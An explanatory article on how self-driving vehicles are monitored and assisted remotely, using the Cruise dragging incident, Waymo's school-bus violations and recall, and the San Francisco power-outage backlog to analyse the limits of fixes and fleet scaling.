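Some monitors check whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD. They can compare its position with a map, measure rain or estimate how far the cameras can see. This works well for limits a sensor can measure, but less well for a condition such as "no impassable water".

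Other monitors, called novelty detectors, look for unfamiliar input. They raise too many false alarms to be trusted to stop a vehicle by themselves, but designers can let a weak warning trigger a mild response, such as slowing down. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 30 m to 14 m, assuming a one-second delay before braking at 6 m/s². If the alarm was false, the passenger loses only a little time.

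Designers can also add a simple program that checks each planned path against fixed rules and blocks any path that breaks them. One rule might forbid the vehicle from moving while it detects an extended stop arm. The checker can block a bad path regardless of why the planner produced it, but it also fails if the perception software misses the stop arm.

If the vehicle cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, and the usual way of doing so, pulling over, can be wrong. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the vehicle pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 m. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but here the vehicle should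 have stayed where it was.

### When the vehicle asks a person

Koopman argues that relying on remote assistants to settle questions such as whether a light is red is safe only under four conditions.

The vehicle has to detect when it needs a remote assistant's help, which is difficult because neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar input. The assistant has to understand the situation, and a live view may not be enough. It would not show a "road closed" sign that the vehicle passed a quarter of a mile earlier, and it might not show a person under the wheels. The assistant also needs enough time and authority to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the vehicle remotely. Finally, the assistant's answer has to be right, because the vehicle may be unable to detect a mistake.

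Remote help, like a handover to a driver, takes time, so it is mainly useful to a vehicle that has already stopped or can stop safely.

Operators describe the assistants as advisers and say the vehicle remains in charge. Koopman disagrees, because the assistants' decisions are essential to safety. Cruise said in 2023 that its vehicles were in remote assistance sessions for 2–4% of their driving time, with about one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo's assistants work in places including Michigan and the Philippines.

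These figures show how much help the vehicles request and how many people are available to give it, but not how often a vehicle failed to request help it needed or how often an assistant was wrong. To find that out, a company would need to review a sample of ordinary drives as well as its help sessions.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle with nobody at the wheel approached such a bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its whole left side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after seeing a media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's vehicles were then driving about two million miles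 a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall report filed on 10 December and published by NHTSA. Waymo's software had long included features to keep the vehicle from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was in the bus's way.

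The behaviour therefore came from an update that interacted badly with an existing feature. Each could look sensible by itself, and passing a list of edge cases with the previous version would not have shown that the new version was safe.

According to the report, Waymo's monitoring detected its first known case on the same day as the Atlanta incident, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued too early. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, a safety committee approved an urgent fix, which Waymo installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on one eight days later, on 2 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations.

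The Austin Independent School District had meanwhile recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a vehicle drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

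These five violations do not show that the fix failed, because some or all of the five vehicles may still have been running the old software. The 19 videos date from between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November. But Waymo's assurance of 5 November was premature if the company had only just begun installing the fix. Wilson counts all 19 violations as coming after the update, which is impossible given these dates.

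The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused. It thought the school-bus fix had already made its vehicles better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). After the floods and closed lanes of 2026, Waymo did restrict its vehicles while it worked on a remedy.

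That comparison depends on how often the vehicles met stopped buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Over about 36 school weeks, that is 194 a week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week before the fix made up about 0.8% of them. Its vehicles did better than other drivers only if they accounted for more than 0.8% of encounters with stopped buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered one.

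### After the fix

On 1 December, after every Waymo vehicle had received the fix, one passed an Austin school bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, a district official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district then offered to help, and in early December it provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two Waymo vehicles. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January, the total had reached 24.

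Five more violations occurred in two months, a lower rate than before, but school holidays took up part of that time. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected nine violations over about six school weeks, with a 12% chance of five or fewer. The drop is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus in clear daylight. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus,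 four of them before the Waymo vehicle did.

The vehicle met Koopman's condition of asking for help in time, and because it was stopped, the assistant was under less time pressure than with a moving vehicle. The assistant's answer was wrong and led the vehicle to abandon a correct response. The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see. Passing traffic may have made the bus look inactive, or the assistant may have been careless. Requiring a second opinion before passing any possible school bus would have made this mistake less likely but lengthened the wait.

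On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The period after the fix was much longer than the few months before it, so the rate of incidents could have fallen even though most of them came later.

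Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". However, a citation requires somebody to record the event and issue a ticket, and Waymo's first known case did not lead to one. Schools were also closed for part of that time. Still, about 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the query, and at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in those weeks. If the district kept enforcing the law as before, the absence of citations is unlikely to be due to chance.

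### Found once and then fixed?

The school-bus case suggests that an edge case can persist after a company fixes it. Waymo detected the behaviour within days of the release reaching most of the fleet and identified a specific cause within weeks, but violations continued for months after the repair.

One explanation is that several problems led to the same illegal manoeuvre. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, according to Education Week (2026). If any of them came before the August release, that release cannot have been the only cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour it described, while Austin alone had 19 violations by then. The remote assistant's mistake needed a separate fix. If an engineer closes the entry "passes school buses" after fixing one cause, the others can still produce the same violation.

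Additional training data may not help either. Koopman speculates that this is because of end-to-end learning, in which one network learns to drive directly from examples. Such a system can learn a wrong behaviour, and engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would remove it. Waymo's account of the August release suggests a simpler reason why the tests in the car park might have achieved little. The vehicles in those incidents had recognised the bus and yielded to it, then decided that they should move. More recordings of school buses would not correct that decision unless they reproduced the conditions that led to it, such as the software treating the vehicle as an obstruction to the bus. Tests with two cars and seven buses in a car park could easily miss those conditions.

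To verify a repair, engineers can replay the original failures, vary them in simulation and check for new problems, such as a vehicle that waits indefinitely behind a bus with a broken stop arm. Waymo began installing its fix six days after approving it. That is enough time to replay recordings and run many simulations, but hardly enough to collect 30,000 new encounters on the road. Releasing the fix quickly was still sensible, because a delay would have left the known fault in service. But Waymo made a mistake by treating the problem as resolved before road data could confirm the fix.

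Wilson reports that Waymo argues recall procedures do not suit software that improves continuously. The argument has some merit, since the recall formally began after every vehicle had the remedy. But the procedure also gave NHTSA a stated defect, a stated remedy and a completion date against which to count later incidents.

### More vehicles, more encounters

A larger fleet meets rare situations more often, as Waymo's growth illustrates. In October 2025, according to NHTSA, an estimated 2,000 Waymo vehicles drove two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles would then have occurred every five weeks on average. With the 4,488 driverless vehicles that Rivers reports for November 2026, it would occur about every two weeks at the same mileage per vehicle. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000, which would meet it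 twice a week.

A company whose fleet grows tenfold has to cut its incident rate per mile by 90% to keep the number of incidents constant. The larger fleet also finds new problems sooner, which helps if the company fixes them quickly. If a fix takes six months, the larger fleet will have ten times as many incidents in that time as the smaller fleet would at the same rate per mile.

### When one cause affects many vehicles

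Some situations affect much of a fleet at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

The software already had a rule for dark traffic lights. Waymo explained afterwards that its vehicles treat such junctions as four-way stops, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the vehicles sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed and vehicles stood waiting.

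An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 70 assistants can handle 140 requests a minute, two each, and the fleet normally makes 60. During an outage, 800 vehicles in one city start asking for help after every five minutes of driving. This adds 160 requests a minute, bringing the total to 220, more than the assistants can handle. The queue grows until each request waits about five minutes, at which point half of the 800 vehicles are stopped at any moment. Vehicles in other cities wait just as long if they share the same assistants. Forty more assistants would prevent the backlog, but they would have little to do on an ordinary day.

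An analyst looking at one vehicle at one dark junction would probably judge its behaviour safe, since it stops and asks for remote help. The danger arises when many vehicles do this at once, because they can also delay fire engines and ambulances. Test distances calculated for independent events and average response times for remote help are of little use in assessing this danger.

Software can also be a common cause. The August 2025 release put the same flaw in vehicles in several cities within weeks. Companies can limit this by installing an update on a few vehicles first, but a flaw that appears only near school buses may not show up in those vehicles before the rest receive the update.

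After the outage, Waymo said it would give its vehicles information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This removes some of the human checks, which reduces the assistants' workload but requires the software to be right more often. Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes too, before they experience one. An earthquake could darken the traffic lights, block the roads and cut the mobile network that connects the vehicles to their assistants.
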